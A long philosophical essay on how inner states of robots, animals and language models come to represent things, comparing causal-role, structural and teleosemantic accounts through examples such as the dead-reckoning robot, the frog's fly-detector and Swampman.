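The dead reckoner, the robot that counts its wheel turns, is simple enough that one can describe the whole causal role of one of its states. When the robot is 3 m east and 4 m north of the dock, the first of its two numbers is −3. On the input side, each metre the robot moves east lowers this number by 1, and each metre west raises it by 1. The number is also linked to other states, for example when the robot uses it to calculate the distance home. On the output side, a negative number makes the homing robot drive west until the number reaches zero. On a causal-role account, −3 represents the dock as being 3 m to the west because the number falls as the robot moves east of the dock and makes it drive the same distance back.

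Part of the role would not be enough to settle the content, because the inputs alone would fit a record of past travel and the outputs alone would fit an order to drive west. The numerals do not matter. Suppose another robot counts in wheel turns of half a metre, and its steering routine makes one turn for each unit in the registers. At the same spot its registers hold (−6, −8), which has the same role, and so the same content, as (−3, −4) in the first robot. In the second robot, (−3, −4) would stand for 1.5 m west and 2 m south.

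Once the vector has this role, it has its content. The robot does not also have to interpret the vector or take it to be about the dock. Greenberg and Harman, in their overview *Conceptual Role Semantics*, say that thoughts have their content because of how people use them. If so, the use claim is true in the weak sense almost by definition, and false in the strong sense. A robot that also marks its vector as unreliable has an extra capacity, and perhaps extra contents, but its vector was already about the dock.

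The account does not support the storage claim either, since both passing and lasting states can have causal roles. But it explains how an idle state can have content. The map reader's floor plan does nothing while the robot is switched off, but the plan would guide the robot if someone switched it on.

Some philosophers feel that causal role cannot be enough for content. John Searle imagined a man in a room who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols and sensibly answers questions in Chinese without understanding a word. A defender of conceptual role semantics can give what Block calls the systems reply. The man does the job of a computer's central processor, and nobody should expect the processor alone to understand. If anything understands Chinese, it is the whole system. The man's ignorance is therefore poor evidence that the whole system doesn't understand, though the reply does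 not prove that it does.

### The same role in a different world

Hilary Putnam raised a more damaging difficulty in 1975. He described a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in every detail except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different chemical, XYZ. Someone on Earth and their double on Twin Earth both think "water is greenish". Their internal states play the same roles, but the thought on Earth is about H₂O and the thought on Twin Earth is about XYZ.

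Two identical dead reckoners in two identical halls raise the same difficulty. Both hold (−3, −4), and each vector is about the dock in its own hall. If someone moves the dock in the second hall, only the second robot's vector becomes false, although nothing inside either robot differs. In a more extreme case, an engineer moves the circuit that updates the two numbers into a machine that mixes paint. The pulses that used to signal movement east and north now signal litres of blue and yellow going into a tank, and the outputs control two pumps, so (−3, −4) makes the pumps take out 3 litres of blue and 4 of yellow. The circuit works just as before, but its numbers no longer concern docks.

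Block answers by dividing content into two factors. The inner factor is the state's role inside the head, which the doubles share. The outer factor is the state's relations to things outside, which a separate theory of reference has to explain. If Block and a reader both think "I am in danger of being run over", they share the inner factor, which explains why both jump aside, but the outer factor differs, so their thoughts are about different people. "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" are about the same man, but they differ in the inner factor, which explains why someone could believe one and not the other.

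Harman prefers a single-factor account, in which roles include relations to things in the world, even things in the past and future. The dead reckoner's vector starts at zero at the dock and leads back there, so the dock is part of its role. Similarly, the role of the paint machine's numbers includes the paint. Block calls such roles "long-arm" and purely inner ones "short-arm", and he has argued that the two versions of the theory do not differ in substance.

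Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore asked what holds Block's two factors together, and whether a sentence could have the inner role of "water is greenish" but be true if and only if 3 is a prime number. Block replies that anyone who believes in both inferential roles and truth conditions faces this question, whether or not they call them two factors of meaning. This is fair, but a two-factor theorist also needs a reason to count a mismatch between role and reference as the thinker's mistake. Without one, the theorist could equally well say that the state refers to something else.

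### Errors and changing beliefs

Both versions have trouble explaining mistakes. If a person sometimes mistakes a coyote for a dog, the actual role of their concept includes responding to coyotes, so the theorist has to explain why it means "dog" and not "dog or dog-like coyote". Saul Kripke raised a similar puzzle about arithmetic. Someone who writes "57 + 65 = 5" may have added wrongly, or may have correctly followed an odd rule that gives the same answers as addition in every other case.

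One reply is that people are disposed to correct their mistakes. The dead reckoner has no such disposition. Block also reports the worry that two people might share every disposition to correct themselves and still mean different things. Another reply is to idealise, as physicists do when they state the law of free fall without mentioning friction. An idealised role for the home vector would leave out cases where someone picks the robot up, so its vector after the lift would count as wrong.

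Idealising works less well when an error is regular. Suppose the dead reckoner's wheels always slip, so that it counts 10 m for every 9 m it travels. It still gets home, because the wheels slip just as much on the way back. An engineer may say that the robot overestimates its distance from the dock. But one could equally say that each unit in its registers stands for 0.9 m and that it makes no mistake. The state's causal role is consistent with both descriptions. The engineer's preference presumably rests on what the designers meant the registers to measure, which is part of the state's history, the basis of teleosemantics.

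Another objection is the problem of holism. No two people have all the same beliefs, so one person may infer "dangerous" from "tiger" while another doesn't. If every inference counts towards a concept's role, they mean different things by "tiger", and each person's concept changes as their beliefs do. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, it seems to follow that people could never communicate.

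A defender can say that only some inferences count towards meaning, such as those that are true by definition. But Quine doubted that anyone can separate these from ordinary beliefs about the world, and Block points out that they would leave "cat" and "dog" with the same meaning. Block later suggested that the inferences that count are those that explain the rest of a person's use of the word. He also thinks that psychology may need only similar meanings, not identical ones. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that measuring similarity requires counting the inferences two people share, and they share an inference only if they share the concepts in it.

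Holism is less of a problem for robots. Suppose another dead-reckoning robot also uses its vector to work out whether its battery will last the trip. Its vector has a richer role, but both vectors stand for a dock 3 m west and 4 m south, because both vary with the dock's position in the same way and guide the robots to the same place. A long-arm account can compare roles by the external things they involve, without first matching all the inferences. This helps with concepts of things like docks and tigers, but not much with a concept like justice.

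### Language models as a test case

Harman and others have argued that reacting differently to red things is not enough to have the concept of red, since a thermostat also reacts differently to different conditions. A thinker must also grasp that whatever is red is coloured and is not blue. Language models, in contrast to thermostats, handle an enormous number of connections between words, but a model that works only on text has never detected light from a red thing.

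Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that such models probably capture much of what words mean, because meaning depends largely on how concepts relate to one another. On a short-arm account, this conclusion is reasonable provided the model's internal states have the right roles. As far as the inner factor goes, a state would be about Paris if mentions of the Eiffel Tower or the French parliament tended to produce it, if it combined with other states as the concept of Paris should, and if it led to answers suited to Paris rather than Lyon. Experiments are needed to find out whether any state does all this.

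The outer factor is harder to settle. The model has had no direct contact with Paris, but most people who talk about Napoleon never met him either. Block mentions causal theories of reference, on which people can pick up the ability to refer to Napoleon from others, even if most of what they believe about him is false. A similar chain runs from Paris through millions of writers to the model's training text. But Kripke, who did most to develop such theories, required people who pick up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the people they got it from, and it is not obvious that a model has intentions. Models that take in photographs or operate software have further links to the world that a long-arm account can use.

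### Ramsey's job description challenge

So far the question has been which content a state has. In *Representation Reconsidered*, Ramsey (2007) asks what justifies calling the state a representation at all. As a graduate student in San Diego in the 1980s, he asked how the units inside neural networks served as representations. People often shrugged and asked what else the units could be doing, which he did not think answered the question.

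In the book's first chapter, *Demands on a representational theory*, Ramsey asks readers to imagine a theory of the mind without representations. It would presumably describe inner states that respond to certain inputs and help to cause behaviour. But many scientists would call those states representations, which would make the theory representational after all. "Representation" then means little more than an inner state that has effects, and the claim that minds contain representations can hardly be false. Ramsey compares this to the history of the celestial spheres. Ptolemy's astronomy needed a solid sphere to keep the stars in place as they circled the Earth. Copernicus held that the stars stand still, but he and others kept the spheres even though they were no longer needed for that purpose.

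Ramsey's job description challenge is to say what a state must do inside a system to serve as a representation. He thinks the challenge is not met by receptors, which are states that regularly respond to some condition and pass the effect on. Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, gives the example of the firing pin in a gun. When the pin touches the cartridge, someone has very probably pulled the trigger, and gunsmiths put the pin there because of that connection. But saying that the pin represents the trigger does not help us understand guns.

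Every working part of a machine has a causal role, which is a problem for the idea that a causal role is enough for content. Block could answer that a part such as a firing pin is not involved in reasoning. He would then have to say which causal processes count as reasoning without mentioning what their states mean, or the account would be circular. He calls this task "daunting", though no more so than the tasks facing rival theories.

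Ramsey accepts representations that form part of a model the system uses to solve a problem, as when a chess program tries out moves on a stored board. He thinks most so-called representations in neuroscientific theories and neural networks are relays. He adds that such theories may well be right about how the brain works and wrong only in calling these relays representations. Some philosophers find him too strict. Robert Rupert, for example, argues that scientists can use the word "representation" for a theoretical purpose without keeping to its everyday meaning.

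### Maps, thermostats and a smoke alarm

One repair, which Ramsey's approval of models suggests, is to require that a representation share the structure of what it represents. In *Action Guidance is not Enough, Representations need Correspondence too*, Gładziejewski defends this requirement against theories on which guiding action is sufficient for representation. In related work he draws four conditions from the way people use maps. The vehicle must correspond structurally to its target, so that relations among its parts match relations among parts of the target. The system must exploit this correspondence to guide its actions. The vehicle must be able to function without causal contact with the target. And the system must be able to detect the vehicle's errors.

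The map reader's floor plan meets the first three conditions. Distances on the plan match distances in the hall, the robot relies on them to plot a route, and it can do so before it senses the dock. To meet the fourth, the robot would have to register an error in the plan when it arrives and finds no dock, which is a form of strong use. Mark Bickhard, who ties representation to action, argues that a system can detect such an error without comparing the representation with the world directly, because the action's failure reveals it. This shows how error detection is possible, but it is not a reason to require it of every representation.

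Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski (2017) used the second condition to exclude receptors. The metal strip in a thermostat gets longer as the room gets warmer, so the order of its lengths matches the order of the temperatures. But if the strip were shortest at the middle temperature, the thermostat would work as before, as long as each length still triggered the right response. The match in order therefore doesn't help the thermostat work.

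Facchin replies that one kind of match always matters, because a receptor works only if its states change in the same order as its target's. If the room goes from cold to mild to hot, the strip has to pass through its cold, mild and hot states in that order, or the heating will go wrong. He also describes robots that are controlled by simple receptors and can search for absent targets or respond to a mismatch between expected and actual input. He concludes that receptors can meet all four conditions.

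Facchin then imagines a smoke alarm on the ceiling of a building where fires leave toxic fumes that stay near the floor. The alarm cannot sense these fumes, so an engineer fits a capacitor, a part that stores electric charge, between the smoke switch and the bell. The capacitor charges while a fire burns and afterwards keeps the bell ringing until it runs down. A longer fire produces more fumes and leaves more charge, so the bell rings for about as long as the fumes last. The engineer also adds a timer that cuts off the bell unless a rise in temperature confirms the fire. The charge now meets all four conditions, although he thinks the capacitor is obviously just a kind of battery.

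Facchin's example persuades only readers who are already sure that a smoke alarm contains no representations. If an engineer charged the capacitor by hand, the bell would ring for about as long as the fumes from a fire of the corresponding length would last. This response makes sense given what the charge stands for, so the alarm uses the charge in the weak sense, just as a steam engine uses the angle of its governor's arms. Facchin objects that if devices like this count, nearly everything does, and "representation" no longer picks out anything distinctive of minds. He is right that weak use is not distinctive of minds, but it still excludes a good deal, including tree rings and readings that only maintenance staff can see, so it can still help to explain how a state guides behaviour.

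### Content that a system has not yet exploited

If a representation gets its content from a match in structure, it might have content that the system has never used. Robert Cummins and several colleagues argued for this in *Representation and Unexploited Content* (2006), and saw it as a problem for theories that tie content to use or function. Suppose the map reader has only used its plan to find the dock, and an engineer then installs a routine that uses the same plan to find the longest clear stretch of floor. The routine works at once. The natural explanation is that the plan already represented the lengths of all the stretches, and that the robot can now use that content.

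A causal-role theorist can respond in two ways. The first is to count what the plan would do if the robot had the new routine as part of the plan's role. This greatly broadens the idea of a role, because with a suitable routine almost any state could do almost anything. The second is to say that before the update the plan held only information about the stretches, which became content once the robot could use it. Both sides agree on what happened to the robot but disagree about when to start calling the information content.

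Not every match between signals and the world should count as unexploited content. Facchin discusses an example of Shea's in which vervet monkeys have three alarm calls for three predators, with higher-pitched calls for taller predators. The monkeys react to each call separately and ignore how the pitches compare. Few people would want to say that the calls represent the predators' heights just because some future monkey might learn to infer height from pitch. The dispute over unexploited content matters less for guidance, because content that a system has not exploited is not yet guiding anything.

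### States that direct action

Most of the states discussed so far describe how things are, but others direct what a system does, as a blueprint specifies where builders should put a wall. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, argues that answers to Ramsey's challenge have neglected these directive states. When a nerve cell in the spinal cord fires, a muscle becomes more likely to contract. Ward classes the firing as a trigger, the directive counterpart of a receptor, and denies that it represents an order to contract.

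On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if it can bring about a particular outcome through different behaviours. A state of the premotor cortex, a brain area involved in planning movement, can lead a monkey to grasp things with different fingers or from different starting positions. Ascribing the content "grasp" to this state explains why the monkey manages to grasp in varied conditions. It is enough that the state would produce varied behaviour if an obstacle got in the way. The state must also make a specific contribution, meaning that small changes to it lead to corresponding changes in the outcome. Brain activity that keeps the body balanced helps with throwing a ball but does not represent throwing.

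Shea's robot moves along a line, driving its wheels by the difference t − r. With t at 6, it rolls forward 4 m if it starts at 2 and back 3 m if it starts at 9, stopping at 6 both times. If someone changes t to 7, it stops at 7. So t meets Ward's test for a directive representation, though it could also describe where the power source is. The arms of the steam governor fail the test because they can move the valve only through one fixed linkage. Their angle could still represent the engine's speed, but as a description rather than an instruction.

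How strict Ward's test is depends on what counts as a different behaviour. A heart can keep nutrients moving at 80 beats a minute or at 90, and if these are two behaviours, the heart's contractions would pass. Ward suggests that what counts might depend on the purpose of the explanation, or that two behaviours might differ only if the part of the system that takes in the state treats them differently. Neither suggestion is fully worked out, and Ward admits that under the first, whether a state is a representation would depend on the context. Ward also accepts that many states scientists now describe as motor commands would fail the test. However, the test does not require strong use. A state can pass by producing the right outcome flexibly, even if the system never checks it for error.

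### Yetman's four conditions

Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, offers a test that applies to brains and machines alike. An internal state R of a system represents some feature if it meets four conditions:

- **Information:** R carries information about the feature, meaning that their mutual information is above zero.
- **Exploitability:** the system can make use of that information.
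- **Behaviour:** using it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to the feature, that is, in a way that small changes in conditions do not upset.
- **Role:** R is a working part of the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

Yetman holds that the four conditions together are sufficient, and takes no position on whether each is necessary. A paper map of Toronto illustrates them. The map carries information about the streets, but if its owner could only use it to soak up spilled milk, that information would not be exploitable. The map also carries information about the ink available at the factory where it was printed, but it does not represent the ink, because nothing its owner does depends on that information.

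The third condition requires robust behaviour but not success, unlike Shea's account, which ties representation to both success and failure. A traveller who always holds the map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, but Yetman thinks it would be absurd to conclude that the traveller has no map. Similarly, if a fault reversed the dead reckoner's steering, it would drive away from the dock on every trip, but its vector would still stand for the way home.

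Yetman argues that some behaviour of language models depends on states that meet these conditions, and that looking up memorised text cannot account for all of it. The four conditions may not satisfy Ramsey, though, because none of them requires the model to treat a state as standing for something. The strip in a thermostat also meets them. It carries information about the temperature, the thermostat exploits that information, the heating copes with an open window or a crowd of guests, and the strip is part of the mechanism. Yetman's test is therefore a good way to tell whether a state guides behaviour in the weak sense, but it does not distinguish minds from thermostats.

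### Content as a gloss

All these repairs assume that there is a fact about what a state represents, and try to explain what that fact consists in. Frances Egan, in *How to Think about Mental Content* (2014) and other work, denies that there is such a fact for most of the content that scientists ascribe. She thinks a computational theory of an ability has to specify which mathematical function a mechanism computes, how it computes it, and how physical states carry out the steps. One of her examples is a theory of reaching, in which the brain subtracts the position of the hand from the position of the target, such as a cup. The theory assigns the states mathematical content, since they stand for the inputs and output of the subtraction. Egan treats the further claim that they are about a hand and a cup as a gloss, which connects the mathematics to the ability the scientist set out to explain.

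The circuit that moved from the dead reckoner to the paint machine illustrates Egan's reasoning. It computes the same function in both machines, and its numbers have the same mathematical content. People say the numbers represent a way home in the dead reckoner because they want to understand navigation, and quantities of paint in the paint machine because they want to understand mixing. Egan does not think these glosses are arbitrary, since they have to fit what the mechanism does in its surroundings. But they also depend on the explainer's interests, so they do not identify a further property of the state that makes it work.

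On Egan's view, a guiding state needs a physical vehicle with a role in some computation, and that role gives it mathematical content. The state need not, in itself, be about docks or cups. The system cannot be required to use it as being about a dock, because that content belongs to people's explanation of the system. Egan therefore agrees with the causal-role accounts that no extra act of interpretation is necessary, but for a different reason. Harman and Block hold that the role gives the state its content about the world, which Egan denies.

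The obvious objection concerns error. After someone lifts the dead reckoner, its content seems to explain why it stops 2 m from the dock. Egan can explain the stopping place without content, using the numbers in the registers and the spot where the robot was put down, but this leaves out the fact that the robot went wrong. She can call the stop an error only relative to what the robot's owners wanted. That is plausible for a robot, but less plausible for a honeybee that misreads a dance, misses the flowers and starves, because its flight was a failure whether or not any scientist took an interest in it.

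## Teleosemantic accounts of content

In teleosemantics, the standard by which the honeybee's flight is a failure comes from history. Animals have hearts today because hearts pumped blood in their ancestors and so helped those ancestors to survive and breed. Pumping is therefore the function of a heart, even a diseased heart that cannot pump. According to teleosemantic theories, inner states get their content from such functions, which belong to the states or to the mechanisms that make and use them.

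If something's causal role is only what it actually tends to do, that role cannot replace the notion of function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of a damaged pineal gland that cannot secrete melatonin. Secreting melatonin is still the gland's function, though no longer its causal role. A function also need not be what usually happens, since the function of sperm is to fertilise an egg and nearly all sperm die without doing so.

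Functions can also come from learning, which preserves habits because of their effects, and from design, as with the dead reckoner's registers. But designed functions depend on what the designers intended, so they cannot explain how the designers' own thoughts came to have content. Teleosemantic theories therefore concentrate on evolution and learning.

### Dretske on indication and learning

In the 1980s, Fred Dretske developed a theory that starts from a strict notion of carrying information, which he called indication. A state R indicates a condition F only if F holds and, under suitable background conditions, the probability of F given R is 1. A state therefore cannot indicate a condition that does not hold. If a fuel gauge sticks at "full" while the tank is empty, the needle does not indicate a full tank. Dretske allowed for error by saying that a state represents what it has the function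 of indicating, since something can have a function and fail to perform it.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske described how a state can acquire the function of indicating something through learning. Suppose a young jay lives in a wood where monarchs are the only butterflies with orange and black wings. Seeing one produces a state R in the jay's visual system, so R indicates a monarch, but at first R has no influence on what the jay eats. Then the jay eats a monarch, which is poisonous, and vomits. Its brain changes so that R now makes it turn away. The change involves R rather than some other state because R indicates the thing that made the jay sick. From then on, R has the function of indicating monarchs. If a harmless butterfly with similar wings enters the wood and the jay sees it, R occurs and the jay turns away. R has then misrepresented the butterfly as a monarch.

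Dretske used this history to answer the worry that R's content explains nothing about the jay's behaviour, since R's electrical activity is enough to move the jay's muscles. He distinguished two kinds of cause. When a visitor presses a doorbell, the press is the triggering cause, which explains why the bell rings now. The electrician's wiring of the button to the bell is the structuring cause, which explains why pressing the button rings a bell rather than opening the garage. In the jay, the sight of the wings triggers the turn. The fact that R indicated monarchs in the past is a structuring cause, because it explains why R now makes the jay turn away rather than peck.

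This explains a habit better than a single act. Once the connection exists, the jay will turn away from orange and black wings even if every monarch has died out. A critic can say that R's past link with monarchs explains the connection, the connection explains the turn, and R's present content adds nothing to the explanation. Dretske could answer that the content consists partly in that past link, so anyone who mentions the content has mentioned part of the explanation. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he continued to hold that the kind of content that explains behaviour requires learning, so this answer doesn't cover innate reactions.

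Dretske also found it hard to say exactly what a state represents. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that draw them towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment free of the oxygen that harms them. A bar magnet can lead them upwards to their death. This looks like misrepresentation if the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free sediment. But they indicated the sediment only by indicating the direction of the local magnetic field, and if that is their function, the bar magnet causes no error. In 1986 Dretske proposed that a creature represents the more distant condition, rather than a nearer sign of it, only if it can keep learning new ways to detect that condition, because then no fixed list of nearer signs could be what the state is for. This seems to rule out perception that works from birth, and he later appears to have dropped it as a general requirement.

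### Millikan, Papineau and the consumer

In *Language, Thought and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Ruth Millikan paid more attention to what happens after a state occurs. On her account, a producer makes a representation and a consumer uses it, and evolution or learning has shaped the two to work together. To find the content, one first identifies the consumer's function. One then looks at past occasions when consumers of that kind performed this function and so helped to preserve the kind, and asks what the world had to be like, given the state, for them to succeed in that way.

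A returning honeybee produces a dance, and the bees that then fly out consume it. In an example from Shea, two seconds of waggling straight up might correspond to nectar 400 m away in the direction of the sun. Bees that responded to such dances in the past found food because there was nectar at that spot. If there is no nectar there today, the dance is false, even if the dancer and its followers behaved as usual. Longer waggling corresponds to greater distance, and the angle of the dance corresponds to the angle of flight. Because one rule covers all the dances, a dance for a place that no bee has ever signalled still has content.

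Bees also needed oxygen and normal gravity to succeed, but it would be odd to say that the dance represents them. A common reply on Millikan's behalf is that only conditions specific to a given state count towards its content, and oxygen and gravity are present whether or not a bee is dancing.

Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, puts the consumer-based idea in a general form. If a consumer whose function is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys in Kenya run up trees at one alarm call, look up at another and look down at a third. The calls stand for leopards, eagles and snakes because the three responses suit those dangers, whatever causes the calls.

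On a teleosemantic account, a monkey's alarm call can mean "eagle" even if most such calls are false alarms. Suppose that looking up for nothing lowers a monkey's fitness by one unit and that ignoring a real eagle lowers it by 1,000. Looking up is then the better response whenever the chance of an eagle is more than about 1 in 1,000. Clouds and aeroplanes could cause 99 calls out of 100, and the call would still mean "eagle", because only the calls for real eagles brought the benefit that made the signalling system persist.

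Papineau also answers the regress of inner readers. On his account, a consumer interprets a state simply by acting in a way that suits some condition, so the monkey's upward glance is its interpretation of the call.

Critics have objected that evolution selects for success, not truth. Papineau describes a thirsty monkey that sets off for a stream that has dried up, and happens to find a pool halfway there. He replies that the belief's function was to fit the monkey's behaviour to water in the stream, so the belief did not perform that function and the monkey was lucky. Beliefs that help because they are false are harder to explain. Perhaps overrating their social standing makes people more enterprising. Papineau says that such a belief has two functions, to encourage people and to guide them in getting what they want, and that only the second fixes its content. For example, someone who enters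 a popularity contest to win $100 will not get the money if the belief is false. This reply is reasonable, but it requires the theorist to say which kind of usefulness determines a state's content, because the content cannot simply be whatever condition made the state useful.

### Shea's theory without consumers

Signals run forwards, backwards and sideways between brain areas, so it is often hard to find one part that takes in representations and turns them into behaviour. Shea therefore does without a dedicated consumer of representations and starts from what the whole system achieves. An outcome is one of the system's task functions if it meets two conditions. First, the system must produce it robustly, in response to different inputs and in different circumstances. Second, the outcome must have helped the system's ancestors to survive and breed, the system must have learned from feedback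 to produce it, or it must have helped this particular organism to stay alive. Deliberate design can also satisfy the second condition.

A plant that closes its flowers only in response to temperature changes does not close them robustly in this sense, but one that also responds to changes in light only just qualifies. The condition also excludes the firing pin of a gun, because the pin links the trigger to the explosion by a single route.

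The history can be short. In one version of Shea's robot that moves along a line, the register t, which sets where the robot stops, changes at random from time to time. If the robot stops at the power source and recharges, t keeps its current value from then on. Reaching the power source has then become a task function through learning, so the robot makes an error if noise later shifts t and it stops somewhere else.

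On Shea's account, what a state represents depends on how the system performs its tasks. The system exploits relations between its inner states and the world. In the robot the relation is correlation, and in a map it is structural correspondence. A state's content is the condition that most directly explains, through such a relation, how the system achieves its task functions.

A correlation is suitable only if it holds for a reason that carries over to new cases. Suppose someone falls ill after eating meat of a certain shade of green and then avoids leaves of the same shade. If the leaves are poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person is right by accident.

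### What the frog's state represents

Philosophers have tested these theories using the example of a frog. When something small and dark moves past, such as a fly or a black pellet, a state in the frog's visual system makes the frog shoot out its tongue. Fodor argued in 1990 that the frog's history cannot settle whether the state represents flies or small, dark, moving things. If all the small, dark, moving things in the frog's surroundings were flies, a mechanism for detecting flies was equally a mechanism for detecting small, dark, moving things.

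Millikan can answer that pellets never fed a frog. The tongue-darting system exists because it caught food, so the state represents frog food. But catching food helps only if the frog also swallows it, digests it and goes on to breed, so one could ask why the state doesn't mean "something that will help me breed". Papineau answers by looking for the job that belongs to one component alone. A heart's job is to pump blood, whereas getting oxygen round the body also depends on the lungs. Likewise, the prey-catching system has done its own job once it has caught an insect, even if the stomach then fails. He therefore concludes that the state represents a flying insect, although he used to think its content was indeterminate.

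Karen Neander raised a different difficulty for Millikan. A frog gains nothing from eating an infected fly, or a healthy one if a crow is nearby, so Neander asked whether the frog's state must mean "uninfected food with no crow around". Millikan replied that the visual system could have the function of matching such a specific condition only if it were sensitive to signs of infection and of crows, and no such signs reach it. This reply seems right, but it makes content depend partly on what the producer can detect, which brings Millikan's view closer to Neander's.

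On Neander's theory, a sensory state represents what the sensory system has the function of responding to. Evolution can favour only sensitivities that animals have, and a frog's eyes are not sensitive to nutritional value, so the frog's visual state represents something small, dark and moving. The eyes also respond to light from the object, but Neander held that they evolved to do so as a means of responding to the object. Error is still possible, since a frog with damage to its thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, will try to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs.

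| Account | What the frog's state represents | Is it an error to snap at a pellet? |
|---|---|---|
| Dretske | Nothing definite, unless the frog can learn new ways to detect flies | Not clearly |
| Millikan | Frog food at that place | Yes |
| Papineau | A flying insect in that direction | Yes |
| Neander | Something small, dark and moving | No |
| Shea | A fly at that place, with no sharp line between "flying insect" and "flying food" | Yes |

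The disagreement is partly about what content should explain. Neander wanted contents that fit the science of vision, according to which the brain represents surface features such as size and motion before it represents what an object is good for. Shea objects that such contents explain failure badly. If a toad moves to a place full of little dark things that are not flies, it will go hungry, and we would naturally say that it keeps mistaking them for prey. Neander could say instead that the toad sees the things correctly, but that such things are no longer food where it now lives. That explanation is less direct, but it still accounts for all of the toad's behaviour.

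Paul Pietroski invented the kimu to challenge consumer-based theories. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red, which they enjoy. Every dawn these kimu climb a hill to see the red sunrise, which keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley. Detecting red has never helped them in any other way, so by Millikan's method the state they enter when they detect red means "no snorf here". Yet a kimu would walk into a crowd of snorf to reach a red flag.

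Papineau accepts the strange content for a kimu whose red-detector only starts the climb. If the kimu also used colour to find apples and avoid blood, he says, the state might well represent red, because redness would be what mattered to all these uses. Shea likewise expects perceptual states to represent features such as shape and size when they feed into many kinds of behaviour. The theories therefore disagree more about very simple creatures than about animals with flexible vision.

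If a researcher stimulated the right cells in a living frog and it snapped at an empty spot, this would be good evidence that the state of those cells guides snapping. But it would not show whether the state means "fly", "food" or "small, dark and moving", because the frog should snap in the same way in each case.

### Storage and use

The frog's state disappears soon after the fly does, and an alarm call lasts only a moment. Both have content on these theories, so teleosemantics does not support the claim that guidance requires stored content. A lasting vehicle such as a map can also have content if it has the right function.

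The mechanism that produces the state or responds to it does have to last. In the jay, learning leaves a permanent connection between R and turning away. Dretske's explanation does not require this connection to be a stored belief that monarchs are poisonous. R is the state with content, and the connection is how R takes effect, much like the wiring that turns the beacon follower towards the stronger signal. The case for calling the connection stored content would be stronger if some other process in the jay also used it, for example to choose food for a chick.

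Use matters more to these theories. For Millikan and Papineau, a state has content only if a consumer has the function of acting on states of its kind. For Shea, the state must contribute to one of the system's tasks. Neander based content on how a state is produced, but she too thought the frog's visual pathways evolved because of the behaviour they set off. All of this is use in the weak sense, since the frog does not have to treat its state as being about anything.

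The frog need not act on the state every time, either. If someone holds the frog's mouth shut as a fly goes past, the state still represents the fly because of what such states did in the past. A new thought can also have content before anyone acts on it. Papineau's example, "old tables make good toothpicks", gets its content from the functions of its concepts and of the system that combines them. So past use, by the same animal or its ancestors, helps to give a state its content, while present use makes the state guide behaviour.

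### Swampman and two weight files

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined that lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical copy of him. This Swampman talks as Davidson does and greets Davidson's friends by name. But he has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so none of his parts has a historical function. On standard teleosemantic theories, his brain states are therefore not about anything, and if he says it is cold, he expresses no belief. Many people find this very hard to accept.

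Part of the resistance may come from the thought that Swampman would be conscious, and that if something looks red to him, he must be representing it as red. A machine version of the story leaves consciousness aside. Suppose a training program adjusts the weights of a small neural network over thousands of trials, until the network reliably steers a robot to its dock. Elsewhere, a faulty disk fills with random digits that happen to match the trained file exactly. For a network with 1,000 16-bit weights, the chance of this is 1 in 2¹⁶⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10⁴⁸¹⁶. Someone then loads the two files into identical robots, which behave the same way in the same situations.

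A causal-role account that considers only what the robots' inner states do, and what they would do, treats the two networks alike. On a teleosemantic account, the trained network represents the way to the dock, provided that its training gave it functions, and the random one represents nothing. (Whether the training of language models gives them functions to do with the outside world is a separate question.)

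The difference in content between the two files can easily disappear. A copy of the trained file shares its history, since the copy exists because of what the original did. If an engineer tries out the random file and keeps it because it works, that choice gives it a function, and it no longer lacks content. Even before then, if someone mixed up the two disks, no test of the files or the robots could show which file had been trained.

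Millikan and Neander accept that Swampman represents nothing. They argue that people habitually infer purposes from complex organisation, which in nature always has a history of selection, and that this habit misleads them in an imaginary case. They compare content to water. Before modern chemistry, people could imagine water that was not H₂O, but such water was still impossible. The comparison supports their view only if content is historical by nature, which the critic doubts.

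Papineau prefers to say that teleosemantics describes what representations in the actual world have in common, so an imaginary Swampman is no counterexample. He admits that a real one would make the theory false. Similarly, he sees little point in insisting that an undesigned object that showed the time would be a watch, because every actual watch has a designer and nobody can work out how a watch functions without asking what its parts are for.

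The tiny chance of a match between the two files supports Papineau's view that complex representational systems do not arise by accident. But his reply is weakest for the simplest systems, which might arise that way. Four weights are enough to connect the beacon follower's two antennas to its two wheels. At 4 bits each, they have only 2¹⁶ = 65,536 possible settings, so a random process would soon produce one that steers towards the beacon. A theorist who counts the difference between the antenna readings as a minimal representation would then have to say why the accidental circuit lacks one.

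Shea argues that without a history there is no success or failure for content to explain. He imagines two swamp systems, Catcher and Misser. Catcher reliably catches moving objects, and Misser just as reliably reaches a little to one side, so objects glance off the edge of its hand. If whatever a system reliably does counts as success, both are successful. An accident that turned Catcher into Misser would then give it a new aim and would not be a fault. Shea thinks history makes such a change a fault.

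Shea also makes the conclusion easier to accept. His theory covers only simple, unconscious processes, so it leaves open whether Swampman has thoughts from the start. A swamp monkey would soon acquire some contents as it learned from feedback and as its actions helped to keep it alive. The robot with the random file would take longer, because its weights are fixed, so it does not learn, and Shea's definition counts staying alive only for organisms.

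Other philosophers tie content to function but do not define function by a trait's history. Bence Nanay holds that a trait has the function of doing whatever would contribute to the organism's fitness. On this view, Swampman's states can have content as soon as he exists. Shea objects that almost any effect would be useful in some circumstances, and that a future benefit cannot explain a system's current behaviour.

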